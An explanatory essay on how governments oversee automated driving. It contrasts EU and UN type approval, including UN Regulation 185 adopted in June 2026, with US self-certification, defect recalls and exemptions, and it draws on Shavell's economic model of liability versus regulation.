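# Staggered national approval of automated driving as evidence on safety regulation

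## Automated driving and the two ways of overseeing it

Automated driving uses hardware and software to do some or all of a driver's work: steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road. Carmakers have sold partial versions for years, and since 2020 a few companies have carried paying passengers in cars with no one at the wheel. Governments have allowed these products onto public roads at different times and under different rules. Those differences may provide evidence about how to regulate risky technologies, including AI systems unrelated to cars.

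Tesla's driver assistance system faced very different rules in the United States and the European Union. The system, which Tesla has sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now calls Tesla Assisted Driving, steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road. Tesla put it on sale in the United States without asking any authority for approval. In the European Union it needed a certificate first, and the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, examined it on a test track and on public roads for more than a year and a half before issuing one in 2026. That certificate is valid only in the Netherlands. It can be extended across the EU only if a committee of member states votes in favour, which may happen on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), a European Transport Safety Council briefing on the system.

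### Who is driving

Engineers sort these products on a scale from 0 to 5, maintained by the professional association SAE International. The scale measures how a person and a machine divide the work of driving, so a higher number does not mean a better driver. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) describes three parts of that work that matter here: controlling the car's direction and speed; watching for other road users and hazards and responding to them; and taking over to bring the car to safety when the system fails or reaches the edge of its operating conditions. Operating conditions, which engineers call the "operational design domain", are the roads, speeds, weather and places in which the maker designed the system to drive.

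A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's, controls direction and speed, and the person does the rest. In the Dutch version of Tesla's system, sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel, though the hands need not be on it. If the driver looks away, the system gives warnings, and if they keep looking away, it becomes unavailable for a while. Under SAE International's definitions, a person who fails to watch the road is still the driver, because the levels describe the role the design gives a person, not how well they perform it.

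At Level 3 the system also monitors the road. The person may attend to something else but must take over when the system prompts them. Mercedes-Benz began offering Drive Pilot, the first such product in the United States, in late 2023. By January 2026 it had paused the offer, as Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Mercedes representatives told the trade publication WardsAuto that the 2026 S-Class would have a Level 2 system in the US instead, while the company's engineers worked on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. The US therefore has less evidence on Level 3 than on the other levels in use.

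At Level 4, the system must also bring the car to a safe stop without help if something breaks or the car is about to leave its operating conditions. The person inside is a passenger. The best-known example is the robotaxi service that Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs in San Francisco and other American cities. SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a one-page chart for the public, lists a local driverless taxi, which may have no pedals or steering wheel, as the example for Level 4. Level 5 would be the same without limits on where and when the car can drive.

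Only products at Level 3 or above count as automated driving systems in the strict sense, and Tesla's assisted driving is below Level 3. RDW says a car with the system "is not self-driving". Under the test on the web page *Driving Automation Definitions*, anyone the maker expects to pay attention is still driving.

Whether a driver must supervise the car affects who is responsible for a crash. With driver assistance, RDW holds the driver responsible throughout, so the maker can blame the driver for failing to catch the software's mistake. Nobody on board a robotaxi has a duty to watch, so that defence is unavailable and attention turns to the company that built the system or runs the service. However, SAE International calls its automation levels "technical rather than legal", and each country's law decides who pays. Supervision also affects the evidence, because a crash rate for a Level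 2 car measures a human and a machine working together, while a crash rate for a robotaxi comes much closer to measuring the machine.

A product's level depends on the role that the maker intends for the user, and SAE International leaves that decision to the maker, so no test can establish the level. If a company tells customers to supervise its product, the product is Level 2, however well it drives. Where the law treats the levels differently, makers therefore have some choice over which rules they face.

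### Checks before sale and checks after

Pre-market oversight means the checks a product must pass before anyone may sell or use it. The main tool in Europe is type approval, a public authority's certificate that a type of vehicle meets the rules. Authorities can also demand track tests and road trials, audit how a company manages safety, or ask for a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

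Post-market oversight begins once the product is on the road. Makers report crashes and keep data from them, and authorities investigate. An authority can press for a recall, which is a formal correction of a safety defect in vehicles already in use and is now often a software update. It can also suspend a company's permission to operate, and injured people can sue.

Two common arrangements fit neither description neatly. Under self-certification, the American system, the maker declares that its vehicle meets the rules and the authority checks afterwards. The rules still exist in advance, but no outsider checks the vehicle before it is sold. Under a staged permit, the authority expands what it allows in steps, for example from testing with a safety driver to paid driverless service, so that it can use the record from each stage when deciding on the next.

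Hardly anyone proposes to rely on one kind of oversight alone, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Review before sale can find only the faults that tests and simulations reproduce, and some faults appear only after millions of miles in ordinary traffic. Oversight after sale can find those faults, but only once the public has been exposed to them. The first global rules for automated driving systems, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, use both. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a manufacturer must submit to audits of its safety management and show, through simulation, track tests and road trials, that its system poses no unreasonable risk. It must then monitor the system in use and report on its performance. The current dispute is over how much a society should try to learn and prevent before release, and how much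 it can safely leave until later.

### When rules in advance beat liability afterwards

The standard economic treatment of the choice between safety rules and lawsuits is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984. Shavell names four factors that determine which to use: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to administer.

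The companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), sets out the reasoning most clearly. A company spends an amount *x* on care, and the more it spends, the lower the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The best *x* for society minimises the total cost, *x + p(x)h*. But a company that fears only lawsuits can pay no more than its assets *y*, and victims sue only with probability *q*. It therefore minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Whenever *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*, the company spends too little on care.

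Suppose a start-up runs driverless taxis, and a software fault could cause accidents costing $100 million. An extra round of testing costs $6 million and cuts the probability of that outcome from 10% to 2%. This reduces expected harm by $8 million, so the testing is worth doing. But if the start-up has only $50 million, it can't lose more than that, so it skips the test because testing would save it only $4 million in expected payments. It would also skip the test if it were rich but victims had only a 50% chance of tracing the accidents to the software and suing. Requiring the test before launch solves both problems.

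A second company might run slow shuttles that could do at most $25 million of harm. The same test would cost $6 million and prevent $2 million of expected harm. A regulator who cannot tell the two companies apart has to apply one rule to both. Requiring the test then gains society $2 million per taxi company and loses it $4 million per shuttle company, so the rule is worthwhile only if there are more than two taxi companies for every shuttle company. Liability avoids this waste because each company uses what it knows about its own risk.

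Shavell's main result is that using both regulation and liability is usually best, and that the regulation should then be looser than it would be without liability. In his numerical example, parties could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and a regulator acting alone should require each to spend $86.12 on care. If the parties have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best requirement falls to $70, because the threat of paying damages leads nearly all of them to spend more than that anyway. If they have $60,000 and face a 50% chance of a lawsuit, the threat is too weak to help, and the best requirement is again $86.12. If victims always sue and parties can always pay, liability alone is enough.

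Makers of driving software know it far better than any authority does, which favours liability. But Shavell also considers a regulator who knows something the companies do not, and an authority that collects crash reports from every maker may be in that position. If the shared danger is greater than companies believe, they will take too little care even when they expect to pay in full. A car crash is easier to trace than a cancer from polluted air, so makers are less likely to escape suit. But at Level 2, a maker may avoid paying because the driver is blamed. Makers also differ in their ability to pay, and software makes that ability harder to judge because one bad update can put the same fault into every car in a fleet at once.

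Acting after harm occurs costs less to administer than approving products in advance. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and components, and it must do this work whether or not a given product would ever have hurt anyone. Courts look only at cases in which harm has occurred. Shavell (2012) showed in a later model that this gives the negligence rule, under which injurers pay only if they took too little care, a built-in cost advantage over regulation. Hearing only these cases also lets courts examine each one in more detail.

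The framework fits vehicles imperfectly. Shavell compared rules with lawsuits, but vehicle authorities can also order recalls and suspend permits, sometimes before anyone has sued or even been hurt. Oversight after sale is therefore stronger than in the model. The model also leaves out the harm from delaying approval, which could be substantial if the product awaiting approval drives more safely than people do.

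### Why staggered approval looks like an experiment

Theory of this kind can identify the quantities that matter, such as how often a review catches a dangerous fault and how much damage a fault does before a recall, but it cannot estimate them. The ideal way to find out would be to assign countries to different rules at random and count the crashes, which no one can do.

A natural experiment is the next best option. It compares groups that circumstances, rather than a researcher, have exposed to different treatments. In the classic case, from London in the 1850s, two companies piped water to houses in the same streets. One drew its water from a sewage-laden stretch of the Thames and the other from cleaner water upstream. The physician John Snow found far more cholera deaths among customers who drank the dirtier water. The comparison was persuasive because the two groups of households were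 otherwise much alike.

Staggered approval of automated driving lets researchers compare what happens on the roads when one government allows a company's product and another delays it. The places that wait show what would have happened without the product only if they resemble the places that went ahead. The product must also be similar in both, and RDW warns that the American and European versions of Tesla's system run different software and are not comparable.

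Views on this record fall into roughly four camps. Some people favour approval before sale, arguing that an outside examiner will find faults the maker has missed or played down, and that other road users never agreed to take part in a test. Defenders of self-certification and recall think that no examiner can foresee enough of what happens in traffic, and that it is better to allow products onto the market, watch them closely and fix them fast. Others want permits issued in stages, with a company gaining access to more roads if it performs well on the first ones. Sceptics doubt that comparing places with different rules can settle anything, because those places also differ in their roads, drivers and methods of counting crashes.

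Much of the disagreement is about facts. The camps dispute how many serious faults a review finds that the maker had not already found, how many people a fault injures before the authority or the maker corrects it, and how many crashes a good system would have prevented while it waited for permission. The sceptics' question, whether crash figures from different places can be compared, comes first because a wrong answer to it would make the other answers unreliable. Even perfect data would leave one disagreement, about who should bear the risk while nobody yet knows how large it is.

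## The case for approval before sale: UN rules and EU type approval

Supporters of approval before sale would put the burden of that uncertainty on the maker. They argue that a person who buys a car with new driving software has chosen to try it, but the cyclists nearby haven't, and nobody can ask them all for permission. A company should therefore wait to put new software on a shared road until it has satisfied an outside examiner that the software is safe enough.

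Shavell sees a maker's better knowledge as a reason to rely on liability. Supporters of approval reply that the public gains little from evidence that the company keeps to itself or never gathers. An authority that can still refuse a launch can require the maker to produce that evidence. After the launch, the authority has to show that something is wrong, and it may depend on the maker for the data. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), rest partly on this reasoning. The European Commission considered such systems too complex for performance tests alone, so makers must also document why their system poses no unreasonable risk over its lifetime.

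In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has no power to approve new technology before sale. According to The Regulatory Review's *Designing a Regulatory Check on Autonomous Vehicles*, the scholar Amin R. Yacoub finds this astonishing and wants Congress to make manufacturers submit new vehicle technology to NHTSA before they install it in cars for sale. His main model is the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before sale but can clear urgently needed ones faster, as it did with a COVID-19 vaccine. Yacoub expects manufacturers to complain about lost profits, and replies that they already lose sales and loyal customers through recalls. Others may object that driving software is less certain to do harm than a faulty medicine. He answers that the software should be reviewed before release because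 nobody knows how large the risk is.

The Regulatory Review discusses the proposal alongside nearly 400 crashes, six of them fatal, that involved cars with "autopilot" between July 2021 and May 2022. At that time the word nearly always meant driver assistance. The count is weak support for Yacoub because it doesn't account for how much the cars were driven or show how many of the crashes a reviewer could have prevented. His comparison with medicines is stronger on consent than on evidence. Pedestrians, unlike patients, have not agreed to the risk, so the moral case for review may be stronger for cars. But vehicle authorities have no equivalent of the trials the FDA usually has, which compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not. Driving software also keeps changing after approval, while a drug stays the same.

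The FIA, which represents motoring clubs as well as governing motor sport, supports common safety standards but expects less of them. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, called the new UN rules a beginning and said the true test would come from experience on the road. He added that a car may be able to drive itself while its owner does not know how to use the system safely. The FIA wants authorities to keep monitoring these systems after approval and to make sure responsibility does not pass to the user while the system is driving.

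### From application to certificate

Type approval puts these arguments into practice. Under Regulation 2022/1426, the maker applies to an approval authority with a file describing the system's operating conditions, sensors, software structure and responses to failure, and when the system asks an operator for help. The maker must explain which traffic situations it used to check the system, including ordinary driving, rare dangers such as low sun that dazzles a camera, and failures in part of the system. The file also contains the maker's statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks.

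Under the European Commission's definition, a risk is unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Because only the overall risk counts, a system could pass despite causing some crashes that no human driver would cause, if it prevented enough others. Applying the definition strictly would require a crash rate for human drivers on the same kinds of roads and in the same weather, which is hard to obtain. It would also require a crash rate for the new system, and there is little data for calculating one before release. The examiner therefore has to rely on the maker's argument about what the tests imply.

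Next, the authority or a technical service, a testing body it has appointed, assesses the file and the vehicle. For cars that park themselves, for example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lists places where the examiner should put an object in the car's path, such as behind a curve, near the top of a downward ramp and in the centre of a parking space. The car must stop, then continue once the path is clear. It must not exceed 30 km/h or hit any person or obstacle in its way. The authority sets the pass mark and can demand extra tests. But the maker specifies the object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, so an undemanding examiner could accept a test that the maker had made easy.

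If the vehicle passes, the authority issues a certificate for the type. The type includes every vehicle with the same essential system design and no other differences that would significantly change the system's performance, so one certificate can cover thousands of cars. The authority then checks that the factory keeps building vehicles that match the approved one, a requirement called conformity of production. The maker monitors how the system performs in traffic and reports to the authority. If the maker later modifies the type, it may need an extension of the approval. UN approvals follow much the same order. The chapters of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, run from the application to penalties for production that departs from the approved type.

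This certificate alone does not allow a company to start a robotaxi service. The vehicle as a whole also needs approval, and the company may need permission from the country where it wants to operate, because each EU member state keeps the right to regulate traffic and local transport.

### Two treaties, one with mutual recognition

A certificate is more useful to a maker if other countries accept it. The 1958 Agreement, a UN treaty on vehicle rules, requires mutual recognition. Once one party's authority has approved a vehicle under a UN Regulation, the other parties that apply the regulation let the maker sell the vehicle without repeating the review. A party can refuse a particular regulation and is then not bound by it. Australia belongs to the treaty even though it issues no type approvals of its own.

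Mutual recognition saves makers and authorities much duplicated work, but it makes each country depend on examiners it does not control. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a requirement about authorities' competence in the draft rules for automated driving would also apply to authorities that only receive an approval. Britain's representative replied that it would apply only to those granting one, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation (*Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). That makes sense if receiving countries do no review, but then a lenient or inexperienced authority could let a fault onto roads well beyond its own country.

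The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 Agreement. They belong to a second treaty, the 1998 Agreement, under which countries write Global Technical Regulations together and enforce them in their own ways. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to begin a national process for adopting some or all of a new regulation. If it decides that it cannot, it must explain why in writing. Countries may set stricter requirements. No country has to accept another's approval or even have an approval system.

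A proposal under the 1958 Agreement needs a qualified majority of the parties present and voting, while one under the 1998 Agreement needs consensus (European Commission, 2025). Governments that want the same technical text under both agreements must therefore find wording that the United States, China and the EU can all accept.

### From traffic jams to driverless vehicles

The first UN rules for approving automated driving, UN Regulation 157, covered only Level 3 driving on motorways, as Galassi, Lagrange and colleagues noted in a paper on the EU's plans for higher levels of automation. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that manages both treaties, adopted the regulation in June 2020. The original version limited the system to keeping its lane at up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited its use to traffic jams. In June 2022 the forum raised the limit to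 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes, with effect from January 2023.

Two months after that vote, the EU adopted Regulation 2022/1426 for vehicles that need no driver. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or on a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking. A vehicle with both manual and fully automated modes may switch between them only at a standstill, which avoids the hardest moment in Level 3 driving, when a distracted person must take over a moving car. A remote operator may help by choosing a new route or confirming a manoeuvre while the vehicle is stopped, but may not drive it.

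Makers could use these rules only under a small-series scheme, which exempted them from some older requirements but capped each type at 1,500 registrations a year across the EU. In 2022 the Commission intended to adopt the requirements for unlimited production by July 2024, but it missed that date. In May 2025 the European Commission (2025) planned to lift the cap for valet parking that year and for the other uses by 2026. In January 2026 the European Commission (2026) called the cap the biggest remaining barrier to highly automated vehicles. The valet parking rules came in March 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) then added such systems to the list for whole-vehicle approval in unlimited series. Neither act lifted the cap for robotaxis or shuttles.

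A cap of this kind limits how many people an unsafe system can hurt, but it also limits how much evidence an authority can gather about whether a system is safe. Suppose a company registered 1,500 robotaxis and drove each of them 50,000 km in a year, a total of 75 million km. If human drivers caused five deaths per billion kilometres on the same roads, they would cause about 0.4 deaths over that distance. A year without a death would therefore be very weak evidence that the robotaxis were safer. The authority would have to judge from minor crashes and near misses, or let the fleet grow.

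### The texts of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum held two votes on the same technical rules. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement voted, all in favour of what became UN Regulation 185. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the rules to the 1998 Agreement as what is now Global Technical Regulation 26. The rules cover automated driving systems but not driver assistance, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times.

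Regulation 185 should enter into force at the end of January 2027. In a treaty notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object, which means at least 13 of the 62. The Global Technical Regulation has no such date because it binds nobody until a country writes it into its own law.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, describes in detail the four main requirements the texts place on a maker. For example, a company that wanted to run a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital would need a safety management system, meaning the staff, procedures and records by which it controls risk from early design until the last shuttle leaves service. Internal and external auditors would check at intervals that people follow those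 procedures.

The company would also need a safety case. In it, the company might claim that the shuttle can cope with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked bus. It would explain why it believes this, perhaps because the shuttle slows down near parked buses and can stop within the distance its sensors cover, and would attach the evidence. The safety case would include such claims for every hazard the company had identified in the shuttle's operating conditions, and as a whole would have to support the conclusion that no unreasonable risk remains.

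The evidence has to come from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, because each has a weakness that the others partly cover. A simulator can run the bus scenario thousands of times at different speeds and in different weather, but it may misrepresent how a person in the rain appears to a camera. A track test with a dummy uses the real camera, but only in a few arrangements. Road driving includes situations nobody thought to simulate, but seldom the dangerous ones the examiner cares about. The company must show that its simulator is credible, for instance by comparing its predictions with track results, and the authority can ask for more tests.

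Finally, the company would have to monitor its shuttles in use, store safety data on board and investigate incidents. It would also have to report what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* calls critical and significant occurrences. It should use what it learns to update the safety case. This answers part of the FIA's concern, because a maker's duties would continue after certification.

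Such monitoring would be more useful if it could reveal danger before people were hurt. The European Commission presented a test of this idea in October 2026, using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American study of ordinary driving. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and estimated time to collision scored 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs. However, the drivers were human, and software may fail in ways that these measures would not detect, such as mistaking a lorry for open sky while keeping a safe distance from everything it recognises.

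The new texts set no maximum crash rate and few fixed pass marks. They include requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The overall standard is a competent human driver, to which the draft guidance adds "careful". This appears stricter than the EU's comparison with manually driven vehicles, whose record includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But the draft guidance leaves each maker to explain how it worked out what a competent and careful driver would achieve.

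This flexibility makes sense because fixed tests would suit only today's designs and known hazards, and a maker could train its software to pass them. A safety case makes the company think about its own product. But approval then depends heavily on the examiner's skill and independence, and two authorities could disagree about the same argument. Richard Damm, who chairs the working party behind the rules, insists that they are "not a compromise on safety". Even so, the need for consensus may have made it harder to agree on numerical limits.

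In September 2026 Britain identified gaps in Regulation 185. Some requirements have no specific provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. A guidance document should help authorities interpret the text consistently, but the World Forum will not vote on it until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Authorities could therefore receive their first applications before the guidance is agreed.

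Governments and safety groups are also trying to change the rules before they take effect. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments for a meeting in October 2026. Most concern how a Level 3 system hands control back to a person. The system would have to give warnings that the person can hear or feel as well as see, make them stronger if the person does not respond, and switch off any film it was showing. It would also have to reduce its control gradually and bring the car to a safe stop if the person never properly took over. By November, GlobalAutoRegs had listed a request to start formal work on amending both texts. Under that request, there would be at least two rounds of changes, with interim drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029.

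### One text under approval and self-certification

The international carmakers' association, OICA, welcomed the texts as a bridge between the two treaties and their different ways of certifying cars. Countries that apply Regulation 185 will enforce it through approval, while a country that relies on self-certification could adopt the same technical requirements. At present, places that enforce their rules differently also have different rules, so either could explain a difference in crash rates. If Germany enforced the same requirements through approval and Canada through self-certification, researchers could attribute more of any difference to the method of enforcement.

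Such a comparison will not be possible for some time. According to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not turn the text into binding regulation. American law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, and "unreasonable risk" is neither. A maker can hardly measure whether its own safety argument is good enough in the way it can measure and certify a braking distance. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, including on safety cases and safety management, and is taking comments until July 2027. China, by contrast, is writing mandatory national standards based on the global text, with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4 and for training users, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

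Britain covers both approval and later supervision in a single law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. After ordinary vehicle approval, a car needs a separate authorisation, which the government may grant only if the car can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A named company is responsible for how each authorised car drives, and a person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for what the system does. The government can demand data from the company, order it to correct a problem, fine it, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. In 2025 ministers planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet to compare with those of other countries.

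### When the software changes

The main objection to approval before sale is that the software keeps changing. An examiner may spend a year on one version, and the maker may replace it a month after the certificate arrives. Requiring a full review of every new version will slow improvements and may delay repairs for dangerous faults, but if new versions need no review, the certificate will soon apply to software that the cars no longer run.

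Defenders of approval reply that the rules already separate important updates from minor ones. Under UN Regulation 156, from 2020, a maker must have an approved process for managing software updates and must check whether each one affects anything the authority approved. The maker can send a new screen menu straight to customers, but may need the authority to extend the approval before changing how the car brakes for pedestrians. Regulation 2022/1426 adds a software identification number for the parts of the system that matter to the approval, so that an inspector can tell which approved software a car should be running.

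This works best when engineers can tell which part of the software an update affects. The manufacturer makes that judgement first, and the authority oversees its process. In some newer systems, the parts are hard to separate. An end-to-end system uses a single AI model for everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Retraining the model to handle one awkward junction could change its behaviour at thousands of others. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN group to consider specific requirements for such systems, because investigators may be unable to see why one made a decision or to reproduce a failure.

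The Netherlands has proposed that the authority approve a company's system for managing AI instead of reviewing each new model. The approval would cover how the company selects data, trains and tests models, controls changes and monitors models in use. A company with an approved system could update its models without fresh approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That would let repairs reach cars quickly, but the authority would be approving the company's methods more than the software on the road, and a well-run company can still release a bad update. The UN group has listed end-to-end systems and the threshold for reviewing updates as topics for its next phase, which begins with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026.

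## The case for self-certification and recall: the United States

American carmakers do not need permission to update their driving software, because no authority approved the original version. A company that finds a dangerous fault can start sending out a repair the same day. Defenders of the American system think this suits software that changes every few weeks, and they doubt that a regulator could write a good test for it.

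The federal braking standard shows how a test can become outdated. Regulators wrote it for human drivers, so it requires a foot-operated brake. A robotaxi doesn't need a brake pedal, but a company that leaves it out violates the standard. The Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. A test of driving skill could become outdated much faster than a rule about pedals.

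Supporters also argue that driving on public roads produces evidence that testing cannot. If a system has a fault that shows up once every 10 million miles, a company that tests it for a million miles has about a one in ten chance of seeing the fault. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would encounter it about 15 times a year, probably for the first time within about a month.

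The public is exposed to the fault during that time, so the argument depends on how fast someone notices and fixes it. The fault will have occurred three or four times if the company recognises the problem and repairs every car within 12 weeks of launch, and about 22 times if that takes 18 months. An examiner who delayed the launch for a year to look for this fault might well have missed it, but would have had a better chance of finding faults that appear more often.

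Recalls and lawsuits give companies a reason to be careful before they launch. By Shavell's reasoning, lawsuits should restrain Waymo more than they restrain a start-up, because Waymo's parent, Alphabet, could pay almost any judgment. Lawyers who sue over crashes are therefore part of the safety system, although Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls their industry the biggest obstacle to the spread of safer cars. Without approval before sale or strong lawsuits afterwards, safety would depend on recalls and the company's concern for its reputation.

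Politicians who want faster deployment mostly argue that it would save lives. Gus Bilirakis, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee responsible for vehicle safety, called automated vehicles "a tool to save lives by reducing human error", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Almost 40,000 people die on American roads each year, a figure also given by his Democratic counterpart, Schakowsky (2026), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*. But that people cause most crashes doesn't show that software would cause fewer, since software also makes mistakes. The argument holds only if a system drives better than the people it replaces, and under self-certification nobody outside the company checks that before launch.

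### From the maker's declaration to the recall

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 created the federal system, under which NHTSA writes Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. These standards must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be objective enough that two laboratories testing the same car should get the same result.

The maker decides whether its vehicle passes, then attaches a label, usually near the driver's door, declaring that the vehicle meets every applicable standard. NHTSA does not have to see the test results before the label goes on, but the maker breaks the law if reasonable care would have shown the declaration to be false. The agency later buys some models from dealers and tests them.

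No federal standard covers how well an automated driving system drives. Brooks (2026), the executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, testified to Congress that the nearest thing is a rule on automatic emergency braking, which the industry keeps trying to delay. A company could truthfully certify a robotaxi that ran red lights, as long as its brakes, lamps, airbags and other equipment met the federal standards. In July 2026 the federal government was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, in response to a series of mishaps, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

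Until such rules exist, NHTSA's main tool against bad driving is its power to act on defects. Congress defined vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, so the agency can seek a recall over dangerous software even though the software breaks no standard. The EU's rules use the same phrase, so European authorities apply much the same test as NHTSA, but they apply it before vehicles are sold.

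A defect investigation usually begins with complaints from owners or with crash reports. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies with automated vehicles to file crash reports. NHTSA's staff open a preliminary evaluation, demand documents from the maker and, if they are still worried, begin a more detailed engineering analysis. If they conclude that a defect exists, they ask the maker to recall the vehicles, and the maker usually agrees. If it refuses, NHTSA can order a recall after giving it a chance to respond. The maker can fight the order in court, where the government has to prove its case.

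Makers start many recalls themselves. A maker that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, then notify the owners and fix the fault free of charge. If it hides the defect or delays, it risks a civil penalty that can exceed $100 million for a related series of violations. The system depends heavily on makers being honest about what they know. Software faults are easier to repair than mechanical ones because the company can update every car at once instead of waiting for owners to visit a garage.

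### Permission to leave out the pedals

A company that wants to sell a vehicle that fails a standard, or put it into commercial service, has to ask NHTSA for an exemption. It might argue that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. The agency publishes the application, takes comments and decides whether an exemption would serve the public interest. It can attach conditions, such as regular reports on how the vehicles perform. An exemption of this kind covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. The process is a form of approval before sale, and the cap is not far from the EU's limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type.

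Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, has been through the whole process with a vehicle that has no steering wheel or pedals. In 2022 it declared that the vehicle met the federal standards. NHTSA investigated the declaration and closed the investigation in August 2025, when it gave Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides. At the end of July 2026 Zoox received a two-year exemption, the last federal approval it needed to charge for rides, as Bode (2026) reported in Techdirt.

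Tesla put its two-seat robotaxi, the Cybercab, into service in Austin, Texas, without going through the exemption process. By September NHTSA was investigating whether the vehicles broke federal standards. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the agency, thought the investigation showed that NHTSA was "super frustrated with Tesla", because the Zoox case had made clear that it expected companies to apply for an exemption if their vehicles lacked human controls. Tesla was able to start service before this dispute was settled, which it could not have done in Europe.

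Under the exemption rules, federal review before launch depends on what equipment is missing from the cabin, which has little to do with whether the software can avoid a child running into the road. Most of Waymo's robotaxis are ordinary cars with added sensors and computers. Because they still have a steering wheel and pedals, Waymo can certify them itself and run them with no one inside without asking NHTSA. If the company removed the pedals and changed nothing else, it would need an exemption.

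In a January 2026 draft of the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed raising the limit from 2,500 vehicles to 90,000. Brooks objected that the draft would also let exemptions last for five years and would automatically approve any application that NHTSA failed to decide within a year. A company could then win approval because NHTSA had too few staff to decide in time. In May the committee voted 48 to 1 to send an amended bill to the full House (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026). That version contained no major provisions on automated vehicles, according to Peters, Fischer and Little of the law firm Holland & Knight (*House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026).

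### States control the use of the road

Federal law covers how companies design and build vehicles. States decide who may drive on their roads and handle traffic law, registration and insurance. The division is clear enough for an ordinary car, since NHTSA regulates the brakes and the state licenses the driver. In an automated vehicle, the driver is part of the product, so both levels of government can claim authority to regulate it.

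Under the 1966 Act, once a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may not set a different standard for that aspect. But no federal standard covers driving competence, so states have written their own rules, which vary widely. Some require permits, while others allow only testing or require a person behind the wheel, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

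Arizona has been among the most welcoming states. Its governor invited testing by executive order in 2015, and a second order in 2018 set terms for vehicles with nobody on board. The legislature wrote those terms into law in 2021. A company tells the state in writing that its vehicles meet federal standards or have an exemption, can obey traffic law, and will come to a safe stop if the system fails. The company also explains to the police how to deal with a vehicle that has no driver. The state does not test the vehicle or make the company go through a series of stages. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, almost three years before California let it charge for driverless rides in San Francisco.

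Texas's rules were even looser at first. A 2017 law let companies run driverless vehicles without a permit, provided the vehicles could obey traffic law and had insurance and a data recorder. It also stopped cities from adding their own rules. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, a company now needs authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before it carries passengers or goods commercially with no human driver.

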